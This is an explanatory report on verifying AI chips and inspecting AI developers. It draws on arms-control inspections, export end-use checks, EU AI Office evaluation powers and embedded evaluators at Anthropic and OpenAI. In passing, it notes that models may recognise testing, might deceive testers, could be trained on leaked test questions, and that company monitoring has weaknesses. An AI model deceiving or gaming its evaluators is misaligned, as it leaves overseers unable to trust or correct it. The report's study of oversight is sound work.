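Someone usually has to visit a data center to find out whether it holds the machines its owner has declared, and what else is in the building. Arms-control inspectors have inspected sites in person for decades, and their rules show how a broad treaty promise can be turned into something a person can see, count or measure.

### What arms-control inspectors do

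In the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty of 1987, the United States and the Soviet Union gave up ground-launched missiles with ranges of 500 to 5,500 kilometers. The treaty allowed "continuous monitoring" of one missile plant in each country, which in practice meant watching the gate. Thirty Soviet inspectors moved to Utah in June 1988 and examined every vehicle leaving the Hercules plant that was long enough to hold a banned missile, according to The Moscow Times' *How 2 Cold War Foes Implemented the INF Treaty*. Thirty Americans lived beside the Soviet plant at Votkinsk and checked its trucks for thirteen years, as Andersson Sundén, Leklem and Maheshwari recount in *How Should We “Inspect” Artificial Intelligence?*

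Inspectors could ignore cars, which were too small to hold a missile, but the host had to convince them that larger vehicles weren't carrying one. START I, a 1991 treaty on long-range weapons, used similar gate checks. The U.S. State Department's *START Treaty Annex 5 to the Inspection Protocol* required an escort to demonstrate "to the satisfaction of monitors" that a departing vehicle contained no undeclared missile.

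New START, which bound the United States and Russia until February 2026, required closer inspection because it limited warheads as well as missiles. Each side could deploy up to 1,550 warheads, and the Congressional Research Service's *The New START Treaty* explains that this limit applied to the number actually on its missiles. Under START I, inspectors only confirmed that a missile carried no more than the maximum for its type, according to the Union of Concerned Scientists' *Verification of New START*.

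Under the treaty's *Annex on Inspection Activities to the Protocol to the Treaty*, the inspectors chose a base and then one missile to examine there. Within an hour of learning the choice of base, the host had to stop moving missiles out of it. The host could prepare the missile's front section out of the inspectors' sight, but they could first check the room for spare warheads and then watch or seal its exits. The host could also cover each warhead, as long as the inspectors could still count them. Each inspector had up to 15 minutes to look, from no more than five meters away. The missile passed if the number of warheads they counted matched the declaration.

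If the host said that an object on the missile wasn't nuclear, it could support this with a neutron detector. Staff took two background readings at least 50 meters away, averaged them and calculated a limit:

limit = average background + 4 × √(average background)

With an average background of 100 counts, the limit was 140. An object passed as non-nuclear if its average reading was no higher than that. Random variation would push a non-nuclear object over the limit only about once in 30,000 tests.

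IAEA inspectors can't stay at every nuclear plant, so they use seals and cameras to preserve what they learned on the last visit. After counting the drums in a storeroom, an inspector can put a uniquely numbered seal on the door. If the seal is intact when she returns, she doesn't have to count every drum again. Cameras serve a similar purpose where people have to keep working. The agency has 400 radiation and other sensors and more than 1,400 cameras, according to *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), a proposed treaty with commentary. Inspectors also compare each plant's layout with the design the state submitted, since an extra pipe could carry material past the measuring point.

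Secrecy is a particular problem under the Chemical Weapons Convention, whose inspectors visit commercial plants. According to NACWC, India's authority for the convention, the plant's staff begin a routine visit by briefing the inspectors for up to three hours. Subject to the terms agreed for that inspection, the inspectors then have "unimpeded access" to the site and can ask questions and read records.

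The convention also lets a state demand a "challenge inspection" of another state that it suspects of cheating. The host may then use "managed access" rules to protect its secrets while still answering the inspectors' question. It can remove sensitive papers, cover equipment, log off computers, or have the inspectors choose a limited number of buildings at random. It can also restrict a chemical analysis to whether banned substances are present, so that the makeup of its other chemicals stays secret. If it keeps inspectors out of a room, it must make every reasonable effort to show by other means that the room is unrelated to the suspected violation. Under the OPCW's *Annex on the Protection of Confidential Information*, managers evaluating an inspector's performance must pay specific attention to how well she has protected secrets.

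### A visit, stage by stage

No AI law yet provides for routine visits of this kind to data centers, but the treaty procedures can be adapted. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (Avellar and Grunewald, 2026) also sets out steps for inspecting exported chips. For example, a data center might declare 10,000 AI chips in 1,250 servers, with eight chips to a server and four servers to a rack. The two sides must agree on several choices before the visit, and each stage could expose different secrets.

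| Stage | What to decide | What the host may want to hide |
|---|---|---|
| Declaration | Totals only, or every serial number | Total capacity; suppliers |
| Notice | Hours or days | Customers' unfinished work |
| Perimeter and power | The host's meter or the inspector's | Spare capacity; expansion plans |
| Racks | Every room, or only the declared halls | Layout; cooling design |
| Serial numbers | Labels, software or a signed reply from the chip | Purchase dates; which chips fail |
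| Seals | On servers, racks or doors | Patterns of repair |
| Network | Trace the cables, or accept a diagram | How the company links chips for training |
| Comparison | On site or back at the office | The full inventory, if it leaves the site |
| Disputed items | Who takes the photograph | Whatever else is in the picture |
| Report | Who gets a copy, and for how long | Details that become revealing when combined |

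**Declaration.** Avellar and Grunewald propose that the company submit its inventory, rack map and delivery records beforehand, along with the names and credentials of everyone who will accompany the inspectors. The inspector should have this declaration before she announces the date. Even a rough figure can reveal a problem. If a company is supposed to have 10,000 chips at a site and the building could hold only 2,000, she can tell that something is wrong without checking serial numbers.

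**Notice.** A week's notice may do little harm to a count of the chips, because removing 1,250 heavy servers would take days. But it may ruin any attempt to see what the chips were doing, because an engineer can stop a computing job in seconds. The inspector can adapt New START's freeze, so that from the moment she names the site, nobody may remove equipment, change the network cables, or delete job records. New START made an exception for emergencies, and a data center would need one for fires and failed cooling.

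**Perimeter and power.** She walks around the building and notes every door, power line, generator and fiber-optic cable. Scher and Thiergart suggest comparing the power a site draws with the power its declared chips should need. If each server uses up to 10 kilowatts and cooling adds a fifth, the declared equipment should draw at most:

1,250 × 10 kW × 1.2 = 15,000 kW, or 15 megawatts

A reading of 21 megawatts would leave six unexplained, enough for another 500 servers with 4,000 chips. The extra load may be ordinary computers that nobody had to declare, in which case the staff can show them to the inspector. A very low reading is also suspicious, because some of the servers could be dummies that use no power.

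The inspector counts all 313 racks, which takes less than an hour at ten seconds each. She also visits the storerooms, because chips still in their boxes count too. She should compare the building with its floor plan, as inspectors do at nuclear plants. If a hall is six meters shorter inside than on the drawing, there may be another room behind the wall.

**Serial numbers.** By the earlier sampling formula, she needs to check the serial numbers of 296 randomly chosen chips for a 95% chance of noticing that 100 are missing. At five minutes per chip, this takes about 25 hours, or a day for a team of three.

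The method of checking chips matters as much as the number checked. The label on the outside of a server may be false, and reading the label on a chip usually means switching off the server and opening it. Software can list the serial numbers in seconds, but the host controls the software. Avellar and Grunewald suggest using serial numbers as a first screen and then having a running chip identify itself cryptographically, as in a hardware attestation, which a plastic replica can't do.

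Seals can't stay unbroken permanently, because staff need to replace chips that fail. Avellar and Grunewald cite a study of 1,056 advanced chips in which about 0.45% a year needed replacing. At that rate, the data center would replace 45 chips a year. If each repair breaks a seal on a rack, the inspector will have to recheck up to 1,440 chips each year. Sealing individual servers instead reduces that to at most 360 but requires four times as many seals. Cameras are an alternative, and placing each one in view of another makes tampering harder to hide.

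**Network connections.** An inspector can tell from the cables whether the chips could work together on a large training run. Under the data limits that Scher and Thiergart favor, for example, chips might sit in groups of 128, with fast connections inside each group and only slow ones to the outside. The inspector could check this by tracing the cables out of each group and reading each connection's speed.

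The host may have the most to lose at this stage. *Proving the Negative* (Daley, 2026) warns that information about connections and chip use could reveal how a laboratory organizes its most valuable work, where its bottlenecks are, and which sites support national security. Under managed access, the host could cover everything except the cable ports and let the inspector choose ten of the 79 groups at random.

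**Comparison and disputes.** Two of the 296 sampled chips may not be in their declared places. Staff find one in the repair room and say they returned the other to the manufacturer last week. The inspector should confirm this with the manufacturer, since the company could have written the shipping record itself. If the chip is missing, one in 296 suggests about 34 missing chips in the whole data center, but the true number could plausibly be anywhere from one to almost 190. This wide range is a reason to take a larger sample before accusing anyone.

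New START also had a procedure for objects that the inspectors and the host disagreed about. The host used its own camera to photograph the object beside a measuring stick, from an angle both sides had approved. The inspectors checked that the print was sharp, and both sides signed it. This would suit a data center well, because the host controls what is in the frame and the inspector still leaves with usable evidence.

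The inspectors' report should list what they examined, what they found and what they couldn't see. Under New START, the host could add a written objection to the inspectors' conduct, and the lead inspector could reply. Both sides would sign the report on a data center before the inspectors left, so that neither could change the record later.

Avellar and Grunewald also propose uploading photographs, with times and locations, to a government database. That would help the next inspector, but a database with pictures and inventories of every major AI site would be an obvious target for spies. Daley proposes letting the host verify what inspectors collected, kept and passed on. For instance, a report could give the number of matching chips while the full list of serial numbers stayed at the site under seal.

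### Evidence from 99 treaty mechanisms

At an April 2026 event organized through Uppsala University, Chennery, Rakhmatulla and colleagues used a database of arms-control rules to study how agreements are verified. Their paper, *Who Watches?*, covers 99 verification mechanisms in 31 agreements from 1959 to 2015. In agreements between two parties, 58 of the 61 mechanisms (95%) relied on the parties' own inspectors. In agreements with more members, 53% of mechanisms did, while 26% relied on a body created by the treaty and 21% on an existing outside organization.

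Institutions were responsible for nine of the 13 challenge inspection mechanisms, though they handled only 21% of all mechanisms. Chennery and colleagues also found that institutional inspectors tended to have access to wider areas, while the parties' own inspectors examined particular items in more depth. A treaty between the United States and China would therefore probably start with each side's own inspectors counting agreed items, and a worldwide treaty would need an institution.

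These figures show what treaties permit inspectors to do, not how often inspectors used those powers or what they found. Permission and practice differ most for challenge inspections, which no state has requested under the Chemical Weapons Convention in more than 25 years. Andersson Sundén and colleagues, who used the same database, observe that states don't accuse a suspected violator that has a powerful ally. They propose that unusual computing data should automatically trigger a visit, so that no government has to accuse another. That would remove a political obstacle, but someone would first have to collect the data and decide how many false alarms to accept.

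The same researchers give three reasons why arms control may be a poor guide to AI:

- Sarin has no civilian use, whereas the same group of chips can train a medical model or a cyberweapon, so inspectors would have to judge capabilities too.
- International inspectors earn about $80,000 to $130,000 a year, and senior engineers at leading AI developers may earn $500,000 to $3 million.
- The chemical inspection rules of 1997 still largely work, but AI changes so much every 6 to 24 months that inspectors would need to keep revising theirs.

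These problems don't seriously hinder counting racks, which doesn't require a top engineer or a theory of dangerous capabilities. The difficulties begin when inspectors try to determine what the chips are doing.

In *Trust but Quantify*, Wan, Miars and colleagues scored 31 agreements on how intensive their verification was and ranked START I, New START and the INF Treaty highest. They attribute this to politics as well as danger, since both superpowers had the same reasons to demand strict checks and the same ability to carry them out. They expect AI rules to rely more on reporting and visits triggered by specific events, because deep access to systems and training data would be harder to obtain and justify.

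### What American export officers can check now

The closest existing practice is the end-use check, in which an official visits a foreign buyer to see whether exported goods are where they should be. The US Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) does this for advanced AI chips, which need a license for export to China. In the early 2020s, BIS had roughly a dozen officers stationed abroad and completed about 1,000 to 1,500 checks a year, covering every kind of controlled product. Avellar and Grunewald say that a small budget and outdated technology still hold the bureau back, and they doubt that the $450 million requested for 2027 would fully solve the problem.

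Inspectors who visit a data center may be shown fake equipment. In 2026, American prosecutors charged three men linked to the server maker Super Micro with diverting servers to China through a Southeast Asian company that bought about $2.5 billion worth of servers in 2024 and 2025. The men allegedly set up thousands of dummy servers to deceive the manufacturer's auditors, according to the U.S. Attorney's Office for the Southern District of New York (*Three Charged With Conspiring To Unlawfully Divert U.S. Artificial Intelligence Technology*).

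*How prosecutors allege Supermicro-linked employees and associates diverted AI servers to China* (2026) reports that some of the dummies allegedly reappeared at a government inspection in December 2025. One defendant and a broker allegedly used a hair dryer to loosen serial-number stickers and move them to the dummies. According to Avellar and Grunewald, a defendant also posed as an assistant from a local law firm during the inspection. These are allegations, and the defendants are presumed innocent.

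Switching on a few randomly chosen servers would have exposed the replicas. The warehouse's surveillance cameras recorded the men at work, so the footage might also have exposed the replicas. An inspector should therefore check the stickers and ask for footage from the days before her visit.

An officer at a data center can count the working chips there that day and check a sample of their serial numbers against export records. But the officer may not know how many chips should be there. Avellar and Grunewald point out that BIS has records of everything shipped to a buyer over time, but not of what the buyer holds now, and that its general rules don't require inventory logs. Only foreign data centers with a special status, called validated end users, must keep such logs and report twice a year. If export records show 12,000 chips and the officer finds 10,000, the other 2,000 could have gone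 to China, been moved to another building or been scrapped.

Some checks don't require an officer to travel. In a video inspection, she can direct an employee with a camera to racks she chooses and have him hold up a code she has just made up, which makes it harder to substitute a prerecorded or AI-generated video. BIS could also demand that a buyer send a randomly chosen chip to an American embassy within 24 to 48 hours. A buyer that had smuggled its chips to China would struggle to get the right one back in time, though embassy staff would need training to recognize a fake chip.

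Chips can also help to prove their own location. A trusted server sends a message to the chip, which signs a reply, and the server measures the delay. No signal travels faster than light, about 300,000 kilometers a second, so the delay limits how far away the chip can be:

greatest distance = (300,000 km/s × round-trip time) / 2

If a server in Singapore receives a chip's reply within 10 milliseconds, the chip is at most 1,500 kilometers away, which rules out the Chinese mainland. Signals in ordinary optical fiber travel at about two-thirds the speed of light, so the real distance is probably below 1,000 kilometers. A slow reply is much less informative, since the chip may be far away or the network may be busy.

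Someone who stole the chip's secret key could answer from a closer machine, and someone who took over the trusted server could report any delay. The method also can't track chips that are still in boxes. Its cost is modest, though. Avellar and Grunewald cite estimates of less than $1 million to develop the chip software and $2.5 million to $12.5 million a year for the servers. Nvidia is developing a version for its Blackwell chips. In March 2026, a committee of the House of Representatives unanimously approved the Chip Security Act, which would require some form of location verification for exported AI chips.

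Since 19 November 2026, the United States has required licenses for advanced AI chips in data centers that supply significant computing power to Chinese companies, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). A data center could now be breaking the law because of who rents its chips, even if every chip is in its declared rack.

An officer can't discover this from serial numbers, but she could ask for a list of the customers who used the most chip-hours, compare it with invoices, and trace who owns the largest customers. A small trading company that rents 3,000 chips would deserve attention because it may be renting them for someone else. Since customer lists are valuable secrets, the host might show her full records for a random selection of customers and only totals for the rest. Avellar and Grunewald list such audits as a new idea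 with medium effectiveness.

### Can visits replace missing technology?

Scher and Thiergart argue that physical access can often make up for technology that doesn't exist yet. Most of the methods they reviewed need years of research, but inspectors could start counting chips and installing cameras immediately. The history of nuclear verification gives their argument some support. Baker found no known major failures in the strongest verification systems, although few states are known to have attempted serious violations under them.

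The argument is convincing for location, since a sealed rack in front of a camera is at least as good as a chip that reports where it is. But counting chips reveals very little about what they compute. At the speed assumed in earlier sections, 10,000 chips could reach the EU's threshold of 10^25 FLOP in about 33 days. An inspector who came once a year on a random date would have only a 9% chance of arriving during such a run. Even if she did, the data center would look and sound the same as on any other day.

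Wasil, Reed and colleagues (2024) accept in *Verification methods for international AI agreements* that inspectors would probably need chips that keep activity logs to detect a forbidden training run. Such logs are not ready. Current chips count their own operations, but Ansari notes that manufacturers designed these counters to find faults, not to resist tampering. Software has recognized AI training with 95% accuracy from measurements such as power and network use, but only when nobody was trying to deceive it.

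Inspectors could be stationed at a data center permanently. The proposed treaty on superintelligence would have countries accept "continuous on-site verification of total chip usage", and its commentary notes that American slaughterhouses can't operate without a government inspector present. The inspectors at the Votkinsk missile plant could rely on missiles leaving through the gate, but a trained model can be sent out over a cable, so inspectors living at a data center would still need to see its job records and perhaps its code.

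Daley explains why governments might refuse inspections. If a government limits access to protect its secrets, the other side remains uncertain and demands more access, which makes the government more afraid of spying. In 1963, the Soviet Union offered three inspections a year to verify a ban on nuclear tests, and the United States wanted seven. They never agreed on a number, and the treaty they signed that year left out underground tests, the ones that needed inspections. Daley also cautions that a system gives no warning if it detects a forbidden training run only after someone has copied the finished model.

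Undeclared sites are a separate weakness, as they were for the IAEA. Satellite images can show waste heat and power lines, but Wasil and colleagues suggest that a government could hide a data center underground or inside a power plant. It could also split a training run among several sites of perhaps 5,000 chips each, which would be harder to spot.

Scher and Thiergart would therefore track the chips from the factory instead of searching for buildings. Very few factories can make the most advanced chips, and inspectors there could count the output or estimate the maximum from the number of machines. If the factories had made a million chips, declared data centers held 960,000 and owners had scrapped 10,000, then 30,000 would be missing, enough for three data centers like the one in the example. Inspectors still wouldn't know where to look for them. The count would also miss chips sold before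 it began, and a country could build its first secret data center from those.

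## Who inspects, and what they are allowed to see

Even an inspector who knows which log to check needs permission to see it, and someone may later be able to cut material from her report or end her contract. Who holds these powers depends largely on who employs her, and there are four main arrangements.

| Inspector | Who pays | Who can refuse | Who can publish | Who can dismiss her |
|---|---|---|---|---|
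| Government staff, such as the EU's AI Office | Taxpayers | The company can't lawfully refuse a valid request | The agency, within secrecy rules | The agency |
| Outside experts appointed by the European Commission | The Commission | The company can object to an expert, but the Commission decides | The Commission | The Commission, on grounds set in advance |
| Auditors paid by the inspected company | The company | The company, by hiring someone else | Depends on the contract | The company |
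| Evaluators placed inside the company | Often the evaluator's own funders | The company | The evaluator, after redactions | The company, by ending access |

Government staff don't always have the powers in the first row. The UK's AI Security Institute tests models before release, but Ansari points out that it does so by agreement with developers, not under a statute, so a developer can refuse.

### What the European Commission can demand

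The European Commission's *Article 92* allows the EU's AI Office to evaluate a model only on two grounds. The Office may check whether a provider complies with the AI Act if the information it has already gathered is insufficient, or it may investigate systemic risk, particularly after an alert from its panel of independent scientists. It must first consult a board of member states' representatives. Any request for access must state its purpose and deadline, so the provider knows roughly what to expect.

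*Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755*, adopted on 20 July 2026, sets out what the request can cover. Under Article 2, the access must suit the aim of the evaluation. The right-hand column gives examples of how an inspector might use each kind of access.

| Possible access | What an inspector could do with it |
|---|---|
| API | Send new test questions |
| Source code | Read how the safety filter decides what to block |
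| Model weights | Compare their fingerprint with that of the tested model, or see how easily retraining removes its refusals |
| Hosting infrastructure | Find out which version the servers are running |
| Power to inspect and change the system's state during use | Alter one setting and watch whether the answers change |
| Every level of access that employees have | Try versions that customers never see |

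A provider could grant this access but make it too slow to be useful. At one request a minute, a test of 30,000 prompts would take three weeks. The Commission can therefore specify a minimum speed and capacity, and the provider must not impose constraints that materially impede the evaluation.

The Commission can also require a provider to switch off logging of the Commission's access, as far as necessary to protect the evaluation. Otherwise, the provider's engineers could read the test questions and train the model to pass. An inspector with access to the hosting infrastructure can check that the logging is off by sending an invented phrase, such as "copper walrus 4471", and searching the provider's logs for it. She should keep her own full record, because someone may later dispute what the model answered or ask who copied a file.

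### Whom the Commission can send

The Commission can appoint outside experts to do the work. Under Article 3 of the regulation, it must consider whether an expert shares owners, managers, staff or resources with a provider. It must also consider the expert's earlier appointments by the Commission, and any contracts with the inspected provider or other providers over at least the previous 12 months. Experts must declare their interests and protect the provider's secrets, and the Commission must assess their security arrangements before appointing them.

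A contract within the 12 months doesn't automatically disqualify anyone, since the Commission only has to take it into account. A strict ban would exclude some of the most experienced people. METR, a nonprofit that tests advanced models, has run pilot risk assessments with OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and Amazon, and several have given it free use of their models. It also provides technical assistance to the AI Office. An engineer who left a developer 18 months ago would fall outside the 12-month period but might still own the developer's shares, so the Commission should read her declaration of interests as well as her contracts.

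The provider can object to an expert but has no veto. The Commission may dismiss her if a change in her circumstances casts serious doubt on her independence, or if she fails to keep secrets safe. It may also do so if the provider's objections "manifestly and unequivocally" prove that she doesn't meet the criteria. That is a demanding test, which should stop a provider from removing a tough expert just by complaining. (The clause points to the wrong paragraph for these objections, which a provider's lawyers may notice.)

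Under Article 4, the Commission normally finds experts through an open call. It can also keep a standing list and appoint experts from it without a further selection procedure, appoint members of its scientific panel directly, or buy expertise through a public tender. A standing list saves time in an emergency, but an expert's ties can change after joining it, so the Commission needs a new declaration of interests before each job.

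### Thirty-six people

*EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026) reports that the evaluation unit had 36 staff in July 2026, days before these powers took effect. One way to judge whether that is enough is to compare it with an assessment METR made at Anthropic this year. *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (Bot Mutiny, 2026) reports that METR used the equivalent of two and a half full-time people over eleven weeks, or about 28 person-weeks, to answer one main question about one company.

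Suppose the AI Office wanted an assessment of that depth every year for 30 models, on each of the four risks that signatories of the EU code must always assess. At 44 working weeks a year, it would need:

30 × 4 × 27.5 / 44 = 75 people

It would need to roughly double its 36-person unit to assess all 30 models in that depth, even if the unit did no other work. At its present size, the unit could assess about 14 of them and would have to rely on documents for the rest.

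The AI Office began with documents, making its first formal requests in August. They were titled "Simple request for information", but Mätzler, a lawyer who represents model providers, says they were not that simple. Providers of systemic-risk models received extra questions about their additional duties. The answers are the companies' own accounts, so the AI Office needs other information to compare them with. It has opened a whistleblower tool, a complaint tool and a reporting channel for companies that build on others' models, and has appointed a lead scientific adviser to support testing.

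Hiring will be difficult. As the comparison with arms control showed, international inspectors earn perhaps a fifth or less of what senior engineers at leading developers earn. American bank regulators had a milder version of this problem, and Congress let them set salaries outside the general civil service scale. Charities can also help. METR's *Updates* records about $71 million in funding commitments over six months of 2026. But if the best-funded evaluators all depend on donors, governments may have to borrow expertise from organizations they don't control.

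### Auditors the company pays

Companies have long paid the accountants who check their books. In 2000, Enron paid its auditor, Arthur Andersen, $25 million for auditing and $27 million for other services. Andersen approved accounts that turned out to be badly misleading. An auditor who offends such a client can lose both kinds of income.

An experiment in the Indian state of Gujarat, where factories had to hire private auditors to measure their pollution, tested whether auditors would report more accurately under different terms. The economist Esther Duflo and colleagues arranged for some plants to receive randomly assigned auditors, who were paid a fixed fee from a central fund. Other staff repeated some of the measurements to check them. The assigned auditors were about 80% less likely to report an illegal reading as legal, and their plants went on to pollute less. Because the experiment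 changed several things at once, the repeat measurements may have contributed as much to the improvement as the payment did. A regulator of AI audits could adopt both the payment method and the repeat measurements.

Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier AI Auditing*, want private auditors to examine AI developers but recognize this danger. They propose that auditors disclose their financial ties, and that standard contract terms stop companies from shopping for a lenient auditor. Anyone leaving a developer for an auditor, or an auditor for a developer, would have to wait before starting the new job. A separate body would audit the auditors, as one has done for American accountants since the Enron scandal. The paper has contributors from METR, Apollo Research and Transluce, all of which would probably gain work from such a system.

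### Evaluators inside Anthropic and OpenAI

Outside testers used to receive a model shortly before its release. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that this is too late. A model can do harm while only the company's staff are using it, and much of the risk depends on the company's procedures. Models may also recognize that they are being tested. Apollo's main example is the attack on Hugging Face, which arose much earlier in development than these tests.

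In September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, promised outside evaluators "employee-like access", and OpenAI's Sam Altman followed. In October, Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced that METR had begun work on these terms. A month later, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* announced a program with Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire as assessors.

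Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) and Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describe each evaluator's own conditions. A Ukrainian news report, *Anthropic дозволяє незалежним дослідникам зазирнути «під капот» з доступом на рівні співробітників* (Сизов, 2026), gives Anthropic's redaction terms.

| | METR at Anthropic | Apollo at OpenAI | Transluce at OpenAI |
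|---|---|---|---|
| Team | Six people | Six people for four months | Six weeks from early December |
| Access | Roughly what Anthropic's own risk teams have | Selected models, training data, test results and monitoring systems | A handful of models, at least one of them internal-only; selected tests and transcripts |
| What the company can remove | Narrow categories set in advance, such as customer data, legal advice and model architecture | Confidential information, but not a finding merely because it is unfavorable | Intellectual property and other non-public information; any result about internal-only models |
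| What the evaluator can disclose about the limits | That Anthropic removed something, and whether this was justified | How the redactions affect its conclusions | Which requests for access OpenAI refused, and how this affected its conclusions |

OpenAI can also ask its assessors to delay publication, while Anthropic has given up any right to veto METR's reports. A delay can matter as much as a redaction if the company releases the model in the meantime. An inspector should compare the dates when the evaluators finished, the report was published and the model was released.

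METR and Transluce take no payment for this work. The Chinese technology site IT之家 reports in *应对AI风险，Anthropic向外部AI监督机构开放类员工访问权限* (2026) that METR also refuses donations from AI companies and their employees. But OpenAI must approve each member of Transluce's team and decides whether to grant further access. Disputes stay within OpenAI's own organization, since Transluce can take them to OpenAI's executives and then to a safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board. That committee will also receive Transluce's unredacted findings.

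METR's first assessment at OpenAI will look for misbehavior in the company's largest reinforcement learning run, a stage of training that rewards a model for good results. METR can set its own priorities within that run. Goodfire instead studies the inside of models, mainly to help OpenAI's researchers fix them. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Mowshowitz (2026) thinks Goodfire's role looks like contract work. He welcomes the program overall but says it falls short of what Altman promised.

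Transluce says its access isn't comparable to an employee's. Its most serious restriction is that it can't publish results about internal-only models, because Apollo's argument for embedding evaluators is largely about unreleased models. If Transluce found that such a model deceived its testers, the board's committee would learn of it, but the public might not.

SE Gyges (2026) points out in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that Anthropic can withdraw METR's access whenever it likes, a problem that the terms Anthropic later published don't solve. SE Gyges also argues that METR has too few staff and is too close to the people it assesses. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works from a shared research center that also hosts some of those employees. An accountant with a close personal relationship to a client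 would normally have to step aside.

METR has published weaknesses it found in companies' internal monitoring, which shows that it will report unwelcome findings. But its record does not establish that a company would keep inviting METR after a finding that stopped a major release.

METR's team at Anthropic uses Anthropic's laptops, so Anthropic could in principle log which files the team opens. The European Commission can have such logging switched off, and a voluntary agreement could give inspectors the same right.

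### When the evidence stays secret

Redaction can remove important evidence from an inspector's report. Between August and October 2026, METR staff assessing Anthropic held about fifteen interviews and studied internal data on computing, staffing and the use of AI. They concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. But METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) says that Anthropic removed most of the evidence the evaluators had found most informative.

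Anthropic had the right to redact any non-public information in this report, not just the narrow categories it announced in October. The work had begun two months before that announcement, which may explain the difference. METR could still state its main conclusions freely, and it listed which important evidence it could and couldn't discuss. Readers therefore know where the gaps are, but they can't check whether another expert would have drawn the same conclusions from the missing material.

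A British parliamentary committee asked Anthropic for the full report. White (2026), who heads Anthropic's business in the UK and Ireland, refused on 4 December because the information could help other developers move faster. White accepted that this "makes it hard for others to verify METR's work". Byrne (2026), who chairs the committee, replied the same day that the risk of publication was no reason to withhold the report from a committee that would keep it confidential, and asked for a copy by 11 December.

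Byrne's distinction is sound, because keeping a secret from competitors doesn't require keeping it from every public body. The Commission can already demand information that it must then protect. If Parliament seems too likely to leak, a second evaluator could read the missing evidence under the same secrecy terms and say publicly whether it supports the findings.

Companies have reason to worry about leaks. METR (2026) sorts information into six levels of confidentiality. At the strictest level, only the researchers working on an unreleased model know it exists, and they use a codename for it. Even so, METR (2026) reported two security incidents this year. In March attackers stole a key that let them use public models at METR's expense, and in May others probed its systems and tried to reach internal data through a connection METR had exposed by mistake. METR believes the attackers obtained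 nothing sensitive but calls both incidents near-misses. An inspector who holds the secrets of five developers is a more attractive target than any single developer, so she should have to pass the same kind of security checks she carries out.

### What employees may tell an evaluator

OpenAI's terms limit whom the evaluator Apollo can interview. If an employee who isn't on an approved list contacts Apollo's team, Apollo has to involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation, according to NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). Sydney Von Arx, founder of the AI safety group Nightingale, told NPR that only two of the four assessors seemed able to talk to employees, and that none could read OpenAI's internal Slack messages.

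OpenAI replied that no standards exist yet for embedded assessments and that it expects to deepen these relationships. Assessors can ask to speak to people who aren't on the list. But Apollo can't publish what an employee says unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI declines to confirm a statement, Apollo can say so. The confirmation requirement helps keep Apollo from publishing a misunderstanding, but it also gives OpenAI some control over the publication of remarks it may find embarrassing. An evaluator should therefore treat what an employee says as a lead and look for a record that confirms it.

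Employees may also fear for their jobs, and those who aren't sure what they may say will probably say less. Anthropic encourages its staff to share information with METR as they would with colleagues working on risk. A written list of what employees may disclose without permission, with a promise not to punish them for disclosing it, would protect them better.

### Do resident examiners go soft?

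Anthropic compares its arrangement to the supervision of the largest American banks, where government examiners work on the premises all year. METR has similar daily access but lacks the examiners' authority, since a bank can't send them away and they can order it to correct a problem. But the examiners' reports are confidential, whereas METR can publish.

Examiners who work inside a company can still miss what matters. JPMorgan Chase had dozens of resident examiners in 2012 when traders in its London office lost more than $6 billion. A Senate investigation found that the bank had told its regulator little about the trades, and that the regulator had not followed up when the portfolio broke its risk limits.

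Some evidence also suggests that examiners become too sympathetic to the banks they work in. After the 2008 financial crisis, the Federal Reserve Bank of New York asked David Beim, a finance professor at Columbia University, to review its supervision. His 2009 report described examiners who deferred to the banks and were afraid to speak up. One person he interviewed had seen this begin within three weeks of starting the job, which suggests that the institution's culture mattered more than how long examiners had worked inside a bank.

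Keeping examiners at a distance also has drawbacks. The economists Radhakrishnan Gopalan, Ankit Kalda and Asaf Manela found that after a federal bank regulator closed some of its local offices, the banks those offices had supervised paid out more cash, borrowed more heavily and became more likely to fail than similar banks. This suggests that supervision can be stricter when examiners are nearby. The examiners had worked near the banks rather than inside them, however, so the study doesn't show how long an examiner should stay inside a bank.

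Regulators try to keep the benefits by rotating examiners. They regularly replace the lead examiner at a large bank, and federal law bars a senior examiner from working for the bank for a year after leaving the government. A regulator can catch an examiner becoming lenient early by comparing a new examiner's first findings with her predecessor's last ones. If the new examiner immediately finds serious problems that are several years old, the predecessor may have stopped looking. At AI developers, assignments so far have lasted weeks or months, so friendships formed before the evaluators arrived are a more immediate concern than long stays.

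### How much confidence an audit can give

Readers of an audit need to know how far the auditors relied on the company's word. Brundage and colleagues propose four AI Assurance Levels, or AALs. At AAL-1, auditors depend heavily on information from the company and mostly reach conclusions about one system. At AAL-2, they use more non-public information, rely less on the company's statements, and assess risk across the whole company. AAL-3 goes further in the same direction, and at AAL-4 the auditors could rule out any deception serious enough to affect their conclusions.

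In January 2026, Brundage and colleagues described AAL-1 as the peak of current practice. They recommended AAL-1 as the starting point for advanced AI in general and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the leading developers. They judged the top two levels not yet technically or organizationally feasible.

The newer arrangements inside the labs have some features of AAL-2. METR saw internal data at Anthropic and questioned its staff, but it concentrated on how much AI was speeding up research, so it didn't assess risk across the whole company. Transluce's pilot is narrower and looks closer to AAL-1. AAL-4 is much harder to reach, because an auditor would need to know that the company had no undeclared models or servers. Employee-level access wouldn't be enough, since a company can hide a project from most of its employees.

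More access also doesn't help an evaluator who can't interpret what she sees. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that Irene Solaiman, who heads policy at Hugging Face, said of the METR arrangement that expertise and repeatable tests matter alongside access. An auditor could make her tests repeatable by keeping the questions, settings and scoring rules, so that a colleague can rerun them under the same secrecy terms.

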